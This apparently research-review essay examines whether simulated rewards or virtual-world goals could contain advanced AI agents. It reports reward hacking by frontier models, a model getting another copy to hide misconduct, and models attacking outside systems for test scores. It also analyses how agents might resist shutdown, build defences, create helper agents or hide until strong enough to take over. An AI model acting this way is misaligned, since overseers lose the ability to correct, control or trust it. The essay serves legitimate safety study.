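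One possible explanation for the spread to other misconduct is that models learn from cheating that they are the sort of system that breaks rules. If so, telling them that cheating is allowed should reduce the spread. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The models that Jose and Stastny trained this way still cheated, but they showed about as little other misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. The designer of a containment scheme could similarly offer the simulated reward openly, so that taking it would break no rule.

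However, giving a model permission to cheat does not reliably prevent misalignment. Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance, with about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model accepted this view when questioned and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad behaviour.

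Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by inserting a severe warning against cheating partway through training. Cheating dipped and soon recovered, but other misconduct still did not appear. Whether the model has permission to cheat therefore cannot fully explain whether cheating leads to other misconduct. They suggest that their more varied tasks may have taught the model a set of separate tricks instead of a single identity as a cheater, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

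### Frontier models in pursuit of a score

Developers' most advanced models also cheat when nobody has deliberately taught them to. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of software tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection. In the second collection, it could see the whole scoring function, which may have prompted attempts to cheat and made them easier.

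METR also changed the wording of one task and ran each version 20 times. The model planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original wording, 95 per cent when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70 per cent when told not to reward hack. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but the model planned to cheat in most runs with every wording. It seemed to understand what it was doing, because when METR asked it ten times after one such plan whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

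At that stage, o3 usually described its cheating openly. A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR also estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

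OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported them. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests. This is the strongest evidence in the group against relying on a desire for reward to keep a system confined, because pursuing a test score led the models to act on the outside world.

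A supporter of containment could answer that the models went outside because the easier routes were closed. Rogero reports that agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating, and that models which behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder ones. This fits the idea that systems take the easiest route to reward, so an easy false reward might have made the attack pointless. But the same evidence suggests that agents could escalate if the easy reward later failed or someone withdrew it.

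Newer models may behave better. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model is given a difficult or impossible task and could attack systems beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted target in 48 per cent of cases when OpenAI removed its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models sometimes recognise tests. Anthropic has written that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance.

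### Do trained models want reward?

All of these models behave as if they want a high score, but they may not want one. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is a tool for changing a model during training and that the trained model may care about something else.

Africa and Ting's training method shows how this could happen. After the model gives a response y to a prompt x, the method changes the model's internal settings in proportion to

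(r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here r is the reward, b is a running average of earlier rewards, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response. The term with ∇ is the direction of change that makes the response more likely. A reward above the average therefore makes the response more common, and a reward below it makes the response rarer. The formula doesn't require the model to have any concept of reward, so Llama may have learned to write high grades only because training strengthened whatever had produced them.

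On this view, training cannot directly strengthen a form of tampering that the model never tries. AIXI would find an untried trick by reasoning, whereas a trained model might have no tendency to look for one. The same limitation applies to honest behaviour. The boat-race models never learned to complete laps because they never tried to.

METR's results also fit this view. METR points out that its tests give the models no reward, so the models' cheating is probably a habit carried over from training. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general desire for reward would have improved their models' scores wherever a score could be gamed, but the models did well in settings that resembled their training and elsewhere often tried one exploit and gave up.

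Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide the best evidence on the other side. The difficulty is that a model that wants to please its grader, the program that scores its work, acts just like a model that wants to help its developers whenever both want the same thing. The researchers separated the two by training copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards some behaviour f and the developers dislike it. The other learned the opposite. The measure is the difference

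R(grader wants f, developers do not) − R(developers want f, grader does not),

where R is how often the model does f. A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader.

In one test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The researchers tested versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise in 87 per cent of cases when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and in 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. The rates for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

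Other comparisons make it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to documents. Across coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences became more influential during training, while differences between the other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. Training GPT-OSS-120B to hack rewards had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

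Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

Turner's claim that training need not produce a desire for reward is consistent with these findings, and the uneven results of Yudelson and Ivanov support it. But at least some models learn to track what their grader rewards and act on it, and more reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency.

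Even this falls short of what containment requires. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, but their test cannot show which kind a model is. The first kind might accept a simulated reward, but the second would have no use for one that no longer helped with its other goal.

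It is also unclear what a simulation would have to provide. OpenAI describes a model that reasoned about how to "maximize final reward" and referred to reward, grades and scores almost interchangeably. If a model's goal were to pass a real evaluation, a number it could set for itself might be of no use to it.

### The offer that these experiments leave out

The results have two possible interpretations. The first is that they are evidence against containment. Training a system to take false rewards can also make it deceptive, and models have already attacked outside systems in pursuit of a score. Developers who tried to create a preference for false rewards might therefore create a more dangerous system than the one they wanted to contain.

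On the second reading, the experiments did not test the proposal. None of the language models could choose a secure and lasting simulated reward. In training, another task soon followed each reward, and in METR's tests there was no reward to keep. Metoyer's gridworld came closer because its agents could repeatedly use an easy source of satisfaction, but the episodes were short puzzles and the agents could affect nothing outside them.

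The second reading is correct about the gap, but it gives little reason to expect that a lasting reward would make a model harmless. If a model receives the maximum reward every time, the running average b in the training formula rises until it equals r, so r − b becomes zero and training stops changing the model. The model would not learn to rest, and it would keep whatever other habits it had.

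A direct test would give a capable agent a secure source of simulated reward and real opportunities to act outside the simulation. The control would be the same agent without that source. If the agent with simulated reward acted outside less often, that would be the first real evidence for containment. Researchers would then need to threaten the reward supply and see whether the agent still refrained from acting outside.

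## Why an agent content with false inputs may still act on the world

An agent that has secured the maximum reward can still lose it if somebody switches the agent off, repairs its sensor or replaces its program. Because these threats come from the real world, an agent that wants its false inputs to continue has an instrumental reason to act there. This is the main objection to using simulated environments for containment. Ring and Orseau gave an early formal version of it in the second half of their paper, where they drop the assumption that nothing can modify the agent's code.

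### An agent that its environment can rewrite

The agents in the first half of the paper could use the delusion box for as long as they liked, so they had "nothing to lose" by it. In the second half, the agent's code sits inside the inner environment, which can read it and write over it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. Each action now has three parts,

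a = (d, aᵉ, c′),

where d still programs the box, aᵉ still acts on the inner environment and c′ is the code that the agent proposes to run next. The environment sends back an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from c′. For the tidying robot, c′ would be the software it wants to run tomorrow, but its owner may install something else overnight.

Ring and Orseau compare their other agents with the survival agent, which scores 1 for each step at which its code is still the original, c₀, and 0 otherwise. Like the reinforcement learner, it gives equal weight to every step up to a fixed limit.

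A survival agent may be quite timid. Once it considers it likely enough that an action would make the environment delete its code for one step and then restore it, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out if the danger has passed. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will stop exploring in some environments and settle into simple behaviour. It would normally leave the delusion box alone, because false inputs carry no information about threats to its code, but it would use the box if the environment rewrote agents for not using it.

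In principle, people could exploit that exception by making it fatal for the agent to leave a simulation. But the agent would then stay inside because of a threat, which it would have a reason to remove if it could.

### When reward and survival coincide

Ring and Orseau's central result about survival covers a special case in which the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton", which takes the same action at every step and makes the box output zeros. The agent can also overwrite its reward while still seeing everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward. The result assumes an optimal agent that already knows its environment and so has nothing to learn.

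Under these conditions,

reward = 1 if and only if code = c₀.

If the code is intact, an optimal agent will have programmed the box to report a reward of 1. If the code has changed, the simpleton is in charge and the reward is 0. Maximising reward therefore means maximising the time the code stays intact, so the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

Ring and Orseau think the argument applies more generally. They write that real-world reinforcement learners with a delusion box can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and they expect agents that must learn about their environment to end up doing the same. They present this as a reasonable assumption and do not prove it.

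The equivalence depends heavily on the box reporting a reward of 0 once the simpleton replaces the agent. If the replacement code kept the box reporting a reward of 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to resist. A designer could try to arrange this by guaranteeing full reward after any modification. But the agent would have to believe the guarantee, and it would then have a reason to protect whatever machinery provided the reward.

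The result also leaves open how much an agent would have to do to survive. If nothing threatens its code, a survival agent can be completely passive. But the model leaves out many of the dangers to a real machine, because its imaginary computer never breaks down or loses power. A real agent would have to protect its hardware and electricity supply as well as its code.

### Agents that have to blind themselves

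Using the box makes survival harder for the goal seeker and the prediction seeker, because it blinds them to danger.

Ring and Orseau expect the goal seeker's behaviour to depend heavily on its goal. It might pursue the goal honestly, or it might first make itself safe in the real world and then use the box for as long as it needs. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. All three involve acting on the world, and eliminating threats could include acting against the people who run the agent.

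However, this goal seeker has little reason to prepare, since each step of delay halves the value of success. A step that guards against interruption is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance of success. If faking the goal takes three steps and the risk of interruption is 1 per cent per step, the chance of success is already 97 per cent, so no precaution could double it. The agent can also reach its goal only once, and afterwards it has nothing to protect. An agent whose goal can be finished is therefore easier to contain than one that wants a continuing stream of reward.

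For the prediction seeker, Ring and Orseau imagine a simpleton that lets the real observations through. These are much harder to predict than the box's output, so the optimal prediction seeker also tries to keep its code intact. A prediction seeker that is still learning needs to look at the world to avoid danger, but it makes prediction errors whenever it does. Ring and Orseau suggest that it may therefore find the box "quite appealing."

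This gives a designer some reason to prefer a simulation that occupies all of an agent's senses to one that supplies only a reward signal. In the full simulation, the agent would have to give up some of what it wants in order to watch the outside world, though it could still secure its position before entering.

### How the horizon changes the decision

An invented example shows when a defence would be worth its cost. An agent receives a false reward of 1 per step and has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down at each step. It can take the reward immediately, or first spend 50 unrewarded steps on a defence that cuts the risk to 0.001 per cent per step. If it counts the next N steps equally, taking the reward immediately is worth

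(1 − 0.99ᴺ) / 0.01.

The agent has a chance of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, of surviving long enough to complete the defence. Defending first is therefore worth

0.99⁵⁰ × (1 − 0.99999ᴺ⁻⁵⁰) / 0.00001.

| Steps that the agent counts | Takes the reward immediately | Defends first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 570 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,700 |

The agent with a horizon of 100 steps stays put, while the other two defend themselves. The switch from staying put to defending happens at a horizon of about 190 steps. All three agents have the same goal and the same false reward, so being content with false inputs does not determine whether an agent will act on the world.

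Discounting has a similar effect. If the agent has no fixed limit but discounts at 1 per cent per step, taking the reward immediately is worth about 50 and defending first is worth about 37, so the agent takes the reward. At 0.1 per cent, taking the reward immediately is worth about 91 and defending first about 570, so the agent defends itself. This may also be why human addiction is a poor guide to how such an agent would behave. People addicted to a drug seldom make elaborate plans to secure their supply for decades, but they often care much more about the near future than the distant one, and the drug may impair their planning.

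The example favours containment in one respect, because the agent gives up its reward while it builds the defence. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can program the box and act on the inner environment in the same step. If the agent in the example could do that, defending would be worth about 70 over 100 steps, compared with 63 for staying put. It would then defend itself over almost any horizon longer than the 50 steps the defence takes. A designer who relies on a short horizon therefore has to make it shorter than the time the agent needs to protect itself, which may be very short for a fast and capable system. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* mentions possible takeover risks even from models that want reward only within the current episode, but calls this "an understudied question".

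People could also reduce the agent's reason to defend itself by making shutdown less likely. Suppose the agent counts reward over 10,000 steps, at one point per step, and could build a perfect defence in 50 unrewarded steps. It would lose about 5,000 points on average if it were shut down at a random moment, so giving up 50 points to build the defence is worthwhile if the total risk of shutdown is above roughly 1 per cent. To keep this agent passive, its operators would have to convince it that they would almost certainly leave it running, which would mean giving up much of their ability to intervene.

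All of these figures are based on a maximum reward of 1 per step. With this limit, extra resources help the agent only by making its reward more secure, but without it, they could also increase the reward. For instance, an agent that wanted as much electric current as possible to flow through its reward wire would have a reason to collect energy even if nobody threatened it.

### Could the agent falsify its expectations too?

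An agent willing to falsify its reward might also falsify its estimate of the danger it faces. Setting its predicted chance of survival to 100 per cent would take far less effort than defending itself against every threat. The agent would then have no reason to do anything further.

The problem with this suggestion is that the agent has to use its current predictions to judge the change before making it. In the example with 10,000 steps, an agent that believed itself perfectly safe would take the reward immediately and expect 10,000 points. But the agent currently predicts that doing this would actually earn it about 100 points, compared with 5,700 if it defended itself first. Falsifying the prediction does not increase the reward, so a reward maximiser that plans well would not do it. The robot would still favour hanging a photograph in front of its camera, because it really would receive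 more points.

An agent might still disable its own planning by accident. Suppose it can edit a program that calculates the value of its plans, but does not realise that the program is part of itself. It might change the program to return the same large number every time. All plans would then look equally good, including those in which somebody switches the agent off. This would make the agent harmless, but only because it was able to break itself and did not foresee the result. A more capable agent would be less likely to make that mistake, and the developers of a broken one would probably try another design.

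The designers could instead build the false expectation into the agent. Michael Cohen considers a version of this in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), an essay that defends his earlier paper with Hutter and Osborne. The agent assumes in every prediction that nobody will press its off-switch, so it does nothing to stop people from pressing it. But it can still foresee that someone might unplug it or bomb the building.

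The agent might also create what Cohen calls a "helper agent" to secure its reward. Switching off the original agent would not stop the helper, whose only goal would be to protect the original's reward channel, even if the computer it belonged to was no longer running. Cohen expects a capable agent to prefer plans that work without further instructions from it, since a plan that failed if it lost contact would have an unnecessary weakness.

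A helper system created by the agent would be a particular problem for containment through a simulated environment. Even if false inputs fully occupied the original agent, the helper would have a goal about a piece of hardware in the real world and no interest in the simulation. To create a helper, the agent would need access to outside computers and enough skill to give another system the right goal. Boxing could restrict that access, but containment would then depend partly on physical and software barriers instead of only on the agent's preferences, as intended.

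### Why an ordinary agent might seize its reward

Ring and Orseau start with an agent that has a delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne ask how an agent without one might come to control its own reward, and what it would do next. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary magic box. The box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward.

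The agent cannot tell from its past rewards whether the reward is the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will learn that it needs to control what reaches the camera.

The argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over a long period in an environment it has to learn about:

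1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, taking into account the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong initial bias against the idea that its reward comes from the physical signal.
4. It can test that idea at a small cost.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
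6. The agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The assumptions do not hold for every system. Cohen's example is an agent that has only ever played chess. It would find "reward comes from winning" far simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess games, so it would probably never consider tampering with the computer. He expects this to change for agents that do economically useful work, because most such work requires a detailed understanding of the real world.

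Once the agent knows that only the camera's input matters, holding up a piece of paper is not enough. The interviewer suggests that it could seal off its surroundings and keep showing the camera good numbers. Cohen asks in reply what would happen if a comet came. The agent has no built-in reason to save energy, so he expects it to take any action that makes its reward more secure, even if that only cuts the chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that the agent could change a value in its own memory. It would expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would need to prevent that too.

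In the horizon example, by contrast, a sufficiently small risk was not worth 50 steps of lost reward. Cohen's conclusion holds only if the agent gives up almost no reward for the extra security. That is plausible if the agent can collect its reward while other machines provide the security, but an agent that had to give up reward for each extra defence would eventually stop adding them.

A related article in The Decoder argues that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

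### What the argument means for containment

Much of the paper's argument explains how an agent would discover that it wants to control its reward signal. A containment scheme would give it that control on purpose, so the agent would not need to form the right hypothesis or test it. The last two assumptions would still matter, because they concern whether an agent with a long horizon could protect the signal from people. The scheme could therefore fail even if several of the other assumptions were wrong.

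Cohen thinks some designs could avoid the problem. One limits how far ahead the agent plans, and another seals the agent in with its operator during each episode. Neither relies on false reward to satisfy the agent.

Keeping an agent uncertain about the source of its reward could also help, but it would not make the agent passive. Cohen describes an agent that stops seeing its reward, so it can never test whether the box or the camera matters. If it were capable enough, it would act on both possibilities. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting that 1 and to improving the world so that the number on the box went up.

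Giving an agent full reward by design could remove a warning sign. Cohen imagines developers who never give a reward above 0.9. If the agent's model of the future predicted rewards of 1, they would know that it expected to take control of the reward signal. In a containment scheme, a prediction of full reward would be normal. Developers might instead check whether the model predicts rewards after the date they have chosen for switching the agent off.

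### Objections to the argument

The argument requires the agent to pursue reward, but trained systems may not. A commenter on Cohen's essay compares such a system to a monk who understands that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation. The monk refuses them because they would replace his present goals with a desire for the drug. Similarly, a system could work out where its reward comes from without wanting it.

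Cohen replies that the agent's deeper motives often do not matter. If it uses the rewards it sees to refine its idea of success, and then pursues success, it is deliberately seeking reward. This argument holds for an agent that keeps revising its goal to fit its rewards, but not for the monk in the example, whose goal stays fixed. Someone can learn a video game's rules from its score and still have no interest in a score obtained by cheating.

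Even if the critics are right, their point does little to help containment. An agent that resembled the monk would turn down the simulated reward too, and it might still try to control the process that delivers the reward. The commenter quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who suggests that an AI would probably want control over its reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. Pope calls this seeking power rather than reward, so a generous supply of simulated reward would not remove the motive.

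The same commenter accepts that advanced agents may intervene in their rewards but does not see how catastrophe follows from the six assumptions alone. This objection is stronger because an agent could protect its reward by locking a door, making a backup or taking over the world, and the argument does not show that it would always need the most extreme option. Whether it would depends on what threatens the reward, what each defence requires and how far ahead the agent looks.

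Cohen expects the extreme option mainly because people would respond to smaller ones. In the Hear This Idea interview, he points out that if an agent tampered with its reward without taking over, people would notice and turn it off. A partial defence could therefore make shutdown more likely. An agent that understood this might leave its surroundings alone until it was strong enough to succeed. Calm behaviour by a weaker agent, even one with a secure supply of simulated reward, would then be poor evidence of how it would behave once it became more capable.

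## Agents whose goals concern only a virtual world

A reward maximiser has a reason to act on the real world because its reward depends on real hardware. An agent that cared only about events inside a computation, such as a simulated house being tidied, might have no such reason. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong developed this idea in a series of posts that began by 2015. In his later versions, the agent shuts itself down as a safeguard once it has enough evidence that something is disturbing its virtual world.

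### A room with nothing outside it

In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, Armstrong imagines a very detailed model of a sealed room that contains a patient with advanced cancer, a month's supplies and some medical equipment. The AI can send commands into the model, and its preferences depend only on what happens there. The room is defined without an outside universe, so it doesn't need to be isolated from one the way a machine in a physical box does.

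The AI's goal is for the patient to be "alive and not having cancer". Armstrong expects its first solution to meet that definition as written but kill the patient. People would then tighten the definition, reset the room and run the AI again. After a few rounds, they could study how the AI cured the simulated patient and try to adapt the treatment for real ones. The method relies on understanding mistakes after they happen, which Armstrong thinks people do better than getting everything right in advance.

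The AI must also have no preferences about later runs, or it might use one run to make the next one easier. Armstrong suggests resetting it each time or giving it a steep discount rate.

One reader objected that the AI has a reason to care about reality as long as reality can affect the model. The reader imagined that an AI whose only goal is to win an online shooting game could look up its opponents' real names and use embarrassing family secrets to distract them over the game's chat. Another reader replied that the room exists only as the problem the AI is working on, much like a maze or a large number to factorise, unlike a game that people set up and connect to an AI. In this reader's view, the AI treats its model of the room as fixed.

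The two readers then disagreed about whether an AI with a fixed model could invent anything. Chess players still find new openings although the rules are fixed, so fixed physical laws should still allow many new drugs and tools. The harder problem is to build a capable AI that never forms a model of anything beyond the room. Another comment on the post argued that this would require a proof covering every model the AI could form, which might be at least as hard as other kinds of boxing.

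### Two hypotheses and a shutdown button

Armstrong's later design puts the AI inside the virtual world. It runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with exactly specified rules, and it has a model of that entire world, including itself. It considers two hypotheses:

- H₁: the model is exactly right.
- H₂: bits in the world, the zeros and ones in its memory, sometimes flip at random.

Armstrong starts from a model because people's physics may be wrong or incomplete, so their beliefs about physical barriers are always approximations. A model is exactly true of the world it defines. If a bit flips in a way the rules do not allow, something in the real world must be interfering with the program. The agent can notice this without knowing anything about people or hardware.

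The agent has a utility u, between 0 and 1, for how well it does its task in the virtual world. It also has a button that sends a signal to the operators and stops the virtual world, the agent included. If it presses the button at step T, and r is a discount factor slightly below 1, its overall utility is

u* = rᵀ · ((u | H₁) + (2 | H₂)).

Pressing the button is therefore worth u if the model is right (H₁) and 2 if something is disturbing the world (H₂), and both values shrink with delay. An agent that is sure of H₁ finishes its task before pressing the button, while one that is sure of H₂ presses it immediately because 2 is more than it could ever get from the task. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) instead considers agents that have shutdown as their final goal whatever they believe about their world.

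The safeguard also covers the agent's own abilities. If the agent found that it could think faster than the rules of its world allow, that would be evidence for H₂ and a reason to stop, whereas most agents would treat the extra computing power as an advantage.

The closer the agent is to finishing, the more evidence it needs for H₂ before it will press the button. Suppose r is 0.99, the agent has achieved nothing so far, and it could complete the whole task in n steps without learning anything more about H₂. If p is the probability of H₂, pressing the button now is worth 2p, and finishing first is worth 0.99ⁿ · (1 + p). With 100 steps to go, the agent presses the button if it thinks H₂ is more than 22 per cent likely. With 10 steps to go, the threshold is 83 per cent, and with one step it is 98 per cent. Armstrong acknowledged that the formula might involve unfortunate trade-offs, and this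 seems to be one of them.

### A reward that sets the threshold

A later version gives the designer more control over when the agent stops. W is the undisturbed virtual world, and W′ is the same world with random disturbances. The agent earns an ordinary reward between a and 1 each turn, where a > 0, and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per turn. If it shuts down, it receives a reward of R′ in W′ and nothing in W.

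The designer chooses two probabilities, p and q, with p the larger. The agent should always shut down when it thinks W′ is more likely than p, and never while it thinks W′ is less likely than q. Armstrong proved that a suitable reward exists whenever

f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ, where f(p) = (1 − p)/p.

The function f gives the odds against W′, so f(0.95) is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

The proof places two limits on R′. An agent that gives W′ a probability of p expects p · R′ from shutting down now. The most it could hope for by waiting is to learn on the next turn which world it is in, then shut down if the world is W′ and earn full reward forever if it is W. It should therefore shut down now if

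p · R′ > p · γ · R′ + (1 − p)/(1 − γ), or R′ > f(p)/(1 − γ)².

An agent that gives W′ a probability of q expects q · R′ from shutting down. The least it could get by staying on is the minimum reward forever, and only if the world is W. It should therefore stay on if

q · R′ < (1 − q) · a/(1 − γ), or R′ < f(q) · a/(1 − γ).

If the theorem's condition holds, the designer can rescale the ordinary rewards to bring a close enough to 1 that some value of R′ satisfies both limits.

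For example, let γ = 0.9, p = 0.95, q = 0.6 and a = 0.9. The ratio f(p)/f(q) is about 0.079, which is below 0.1, so the condition holds. R′ must be strictly between 0.0526/0.01, or about 5.26, and 0.667 × 0.9/0.1, or 6.0, so 5.5 works. At 95 per cent, shutting down is worth 5.225 and waiting is worth at most 5.203. At 60 per cent, shutting down is worth 3.3 and staying on is worth at least 3.6.

Suppose this agent initially thinks W′ is 1 per cent likely, then notices a series of oddities, each ten times as likely in W′ as in W. Its estimate rises to about 9 per cent after one oddity, 50 per cent after two, 91 per cent after three and 99 per cent after four. The theorem guarantees that the agent keeps working after two oddities and shuts down after four. The theorem does not determine what the agent does after three, because 91 per cent lies between q and p.

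That gap is wider for agents that care more about the future. Armstrong also showed that the designer can narrow it by requiring the probability to stay above p, or below q, for n turns in a row. The condition then becomes f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γⁿ. The table shows how high p has to be when q is 0.6.

| Discount factor γ | One turn | Ten turns in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 70% |
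| 0.99 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 0.999 | 99.93% | 99.3% |

A very patient agent may therefore keep working until it is almost certain that something is wrong. It loses little by waiting, and if it stopped while its world was undisturbed, it could lose a long future of ordinary reward.

The proof assumes the agent earns ordinary reward only in W. If the agent also earned it in W′, continuing to run there could be worth up to 10 points in the worked example, and a shutdown reward of 5.5 would not be enough to make it shut down. The designer could withhold ordinary reward in W′, or add 1/(1 − γ), here 10 points, to R′ and move the value of a closer to 1. Neither change alters the theorem's condition.

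### What the agent is allowed to suspect

The theorem takes the agent's probabilities as given, so the design depends on what W′ contains. *The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds* points out that real faults are likely to be more systematic than random bit flips. Bad hardware, for example, might affect one corner of the virtual world. An agent that assumes a single error rate for the whole world would model such a fault poorly. Allowing a separate rate for every bit would improve the fit and should make the agent suspicious sooner, but with so many rates to estimate, it might need a lot of evidence before the advantage showed. Armstrong concludes that W′ should include almost every structured process that could flip bits at random.

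Armstrong makes an exception for processes that respond to the agent. Suppose that heavy calculations strain the hardware and cause errors. On some real memory chips, for example, a program can flip bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, a technique called Rowhammer. The agent would predict its world better if it could consider this explanation, but Armstrong thinks designers must rule it out, because an agent that believes its actions can affect whatever is disturbing its world may start to investigate. It might wonder whether people are watching and set up a "honeypot", something tempting enough that people would react to it.

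The agent must therefore not consider the possibility, though it is true, that people run its world and may intervene because of what it does. It may suspect only disturbances that its own behaviour does not cause. Armstrong would also exclude disturbances from other complex AIs, because the agent might reason about what they would do even if it could not affect them.

The shutdown reward makes this restriction more important. In the worked example, an agent earns 5.5 points for shutting down in W′ but nothing for doing so in W, so the agent benefits from knowing which world it is in. If it thought it could provoke a reaction from outside, it would have a reason to try.

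Every bit in W follows the rules, so a single unmistakable flip is enough to rule W out. The agent then shuts down, even if its hypothesis about what caused the flip is false. The restriction matters more when the evidence is unclear, as it often would be, because an agent is much smaller than its world and cannot check every bit.

Armstrong thinks designers could test a choice of W′ before running a dangerous AI with it. They could deliberately flip bits in many patterns and check that a weak agent stops. Such tests would show whether the agent notices the faults the designers thought of, but would reveal less about whether a much more capable agent could arrive at the forbidden explanation in some other form.

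### Why Armstrong gave up on an agent that knows about people

An agent that shuts down at the first sign of the real world is fragile, because a harmless hardware error can end its work. Armstrong first hoped to build an agent that could know about the real world and ignore it. He would have asked it to find the best action "that could be computed by machine A", and told it that it was machine A. The agent could then reason that machine A could compute any answer the agent found. It could no longer assume this if it gained extra computing power, so it would have no reason to modify itself.

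The idea is flawed because an agent determined not to modify itself would also try to stop others from modifying it. People can modify the machine, so the agent would have a preference about the real world, and Armstrong feared that it might devote an isolated part of itself to manipulating that world. Such an agent resembles Ring and Orseau's survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its code unmodified. Armstrong dropped the idea in favour of an agent that does not know about people.

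Armstrong's *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* also describes a version without any virtual world, in which the agent cares only about what happens before a set time.

### Virtual paperclips and abstract worlds

According to an objection made in 2010, virtual goals may not keep an agent out of the real world. An agent that wants as many virtual paperclips as possible could run a virtual factory on virtual energy, but it would get far more paperclips by taking control of the physical computer and copying them directly into memory. It would then have a reason to turn the rest of the universe into memory as well. It is also unclear how the agent would interpret its goal once it learned about the real world, and whether it would start counting physical paperclips.

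The objection works if the agent's goal is about what a physical computer contains, but in Armstrong's design the goal is about what happens under the rules of the virtual world. Paperclips that appear in memory without a factory break those rules, so they would be evidence of W′ and a reason to shut down.

A more abstract version of the idea treats both the agent and its toy world as mathematical objects. One possible mathematical structure is a small world with physics much like ours, in which an AI on idealised hardware tries to bring about some result. People run a copy of this structure to watch what the AI does and imitate it. Changing the copy cannot change the structure, just as a misprint in a table of prime numbers does not change which numbers are prime.

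One objection is that the agent would still benefit from more computing power. Even if a bigger computer could not change the toy world, the agent could use it to find a better plan. The designer would apparently need an agent that wants to know what it would do with no extra computing power, which seems very hard to specify.

The reply is that the agent's own hardware is part of the mathematical structure. Suppose the structure gives the agent a thousand operations per turn for a million turns, or a billion operations in all. If the agent used a million of them on a message meant to persuade the people watching to buy a faster computer, those people might then run a similar agent with more operations. But the structure contains no people and no faster computer, so the agent would have wasted a million operations. An accurate copy of the agent would reject the plan for the same reason.

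This answers the objection if the agent reasons as part of the structure. Critics have found this oddly fatalistic for an agent with preferences, because it has to disregard what its physical copy could achieve. The same program can be described as a physical machine trying to change a computer's memory or as an abstract process acting on another abstract process. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour until the program finds a way to affect the real world. What it does then depends on how its designers wrote its goal and which hypotheses it can consider, not on whether people call it abstract.

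### How a search for better models could reveal the real world

The most serious objection is that a capable agent might come to model its toy world as a program running inside a physical universe. Even a modest toy world is too complicated to plan in exactly, so the agent would look for simpler models that predict it well enough, and this could be one of them. The model is false of the abstract toy world, but it would pass if the agent tested it by trying to exploit a fault in the program, because the toy world the agent can actually experiment on does run on a physical computer.

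A designer could give the agent a fixed set of concepts and forbid it to look for others. The counter-argument is that searching for new models is what makes an agent intelligent, and that no practical agent could solve hard problems without it. If so, the restriction that makes the agent safe would also make it much less capable.

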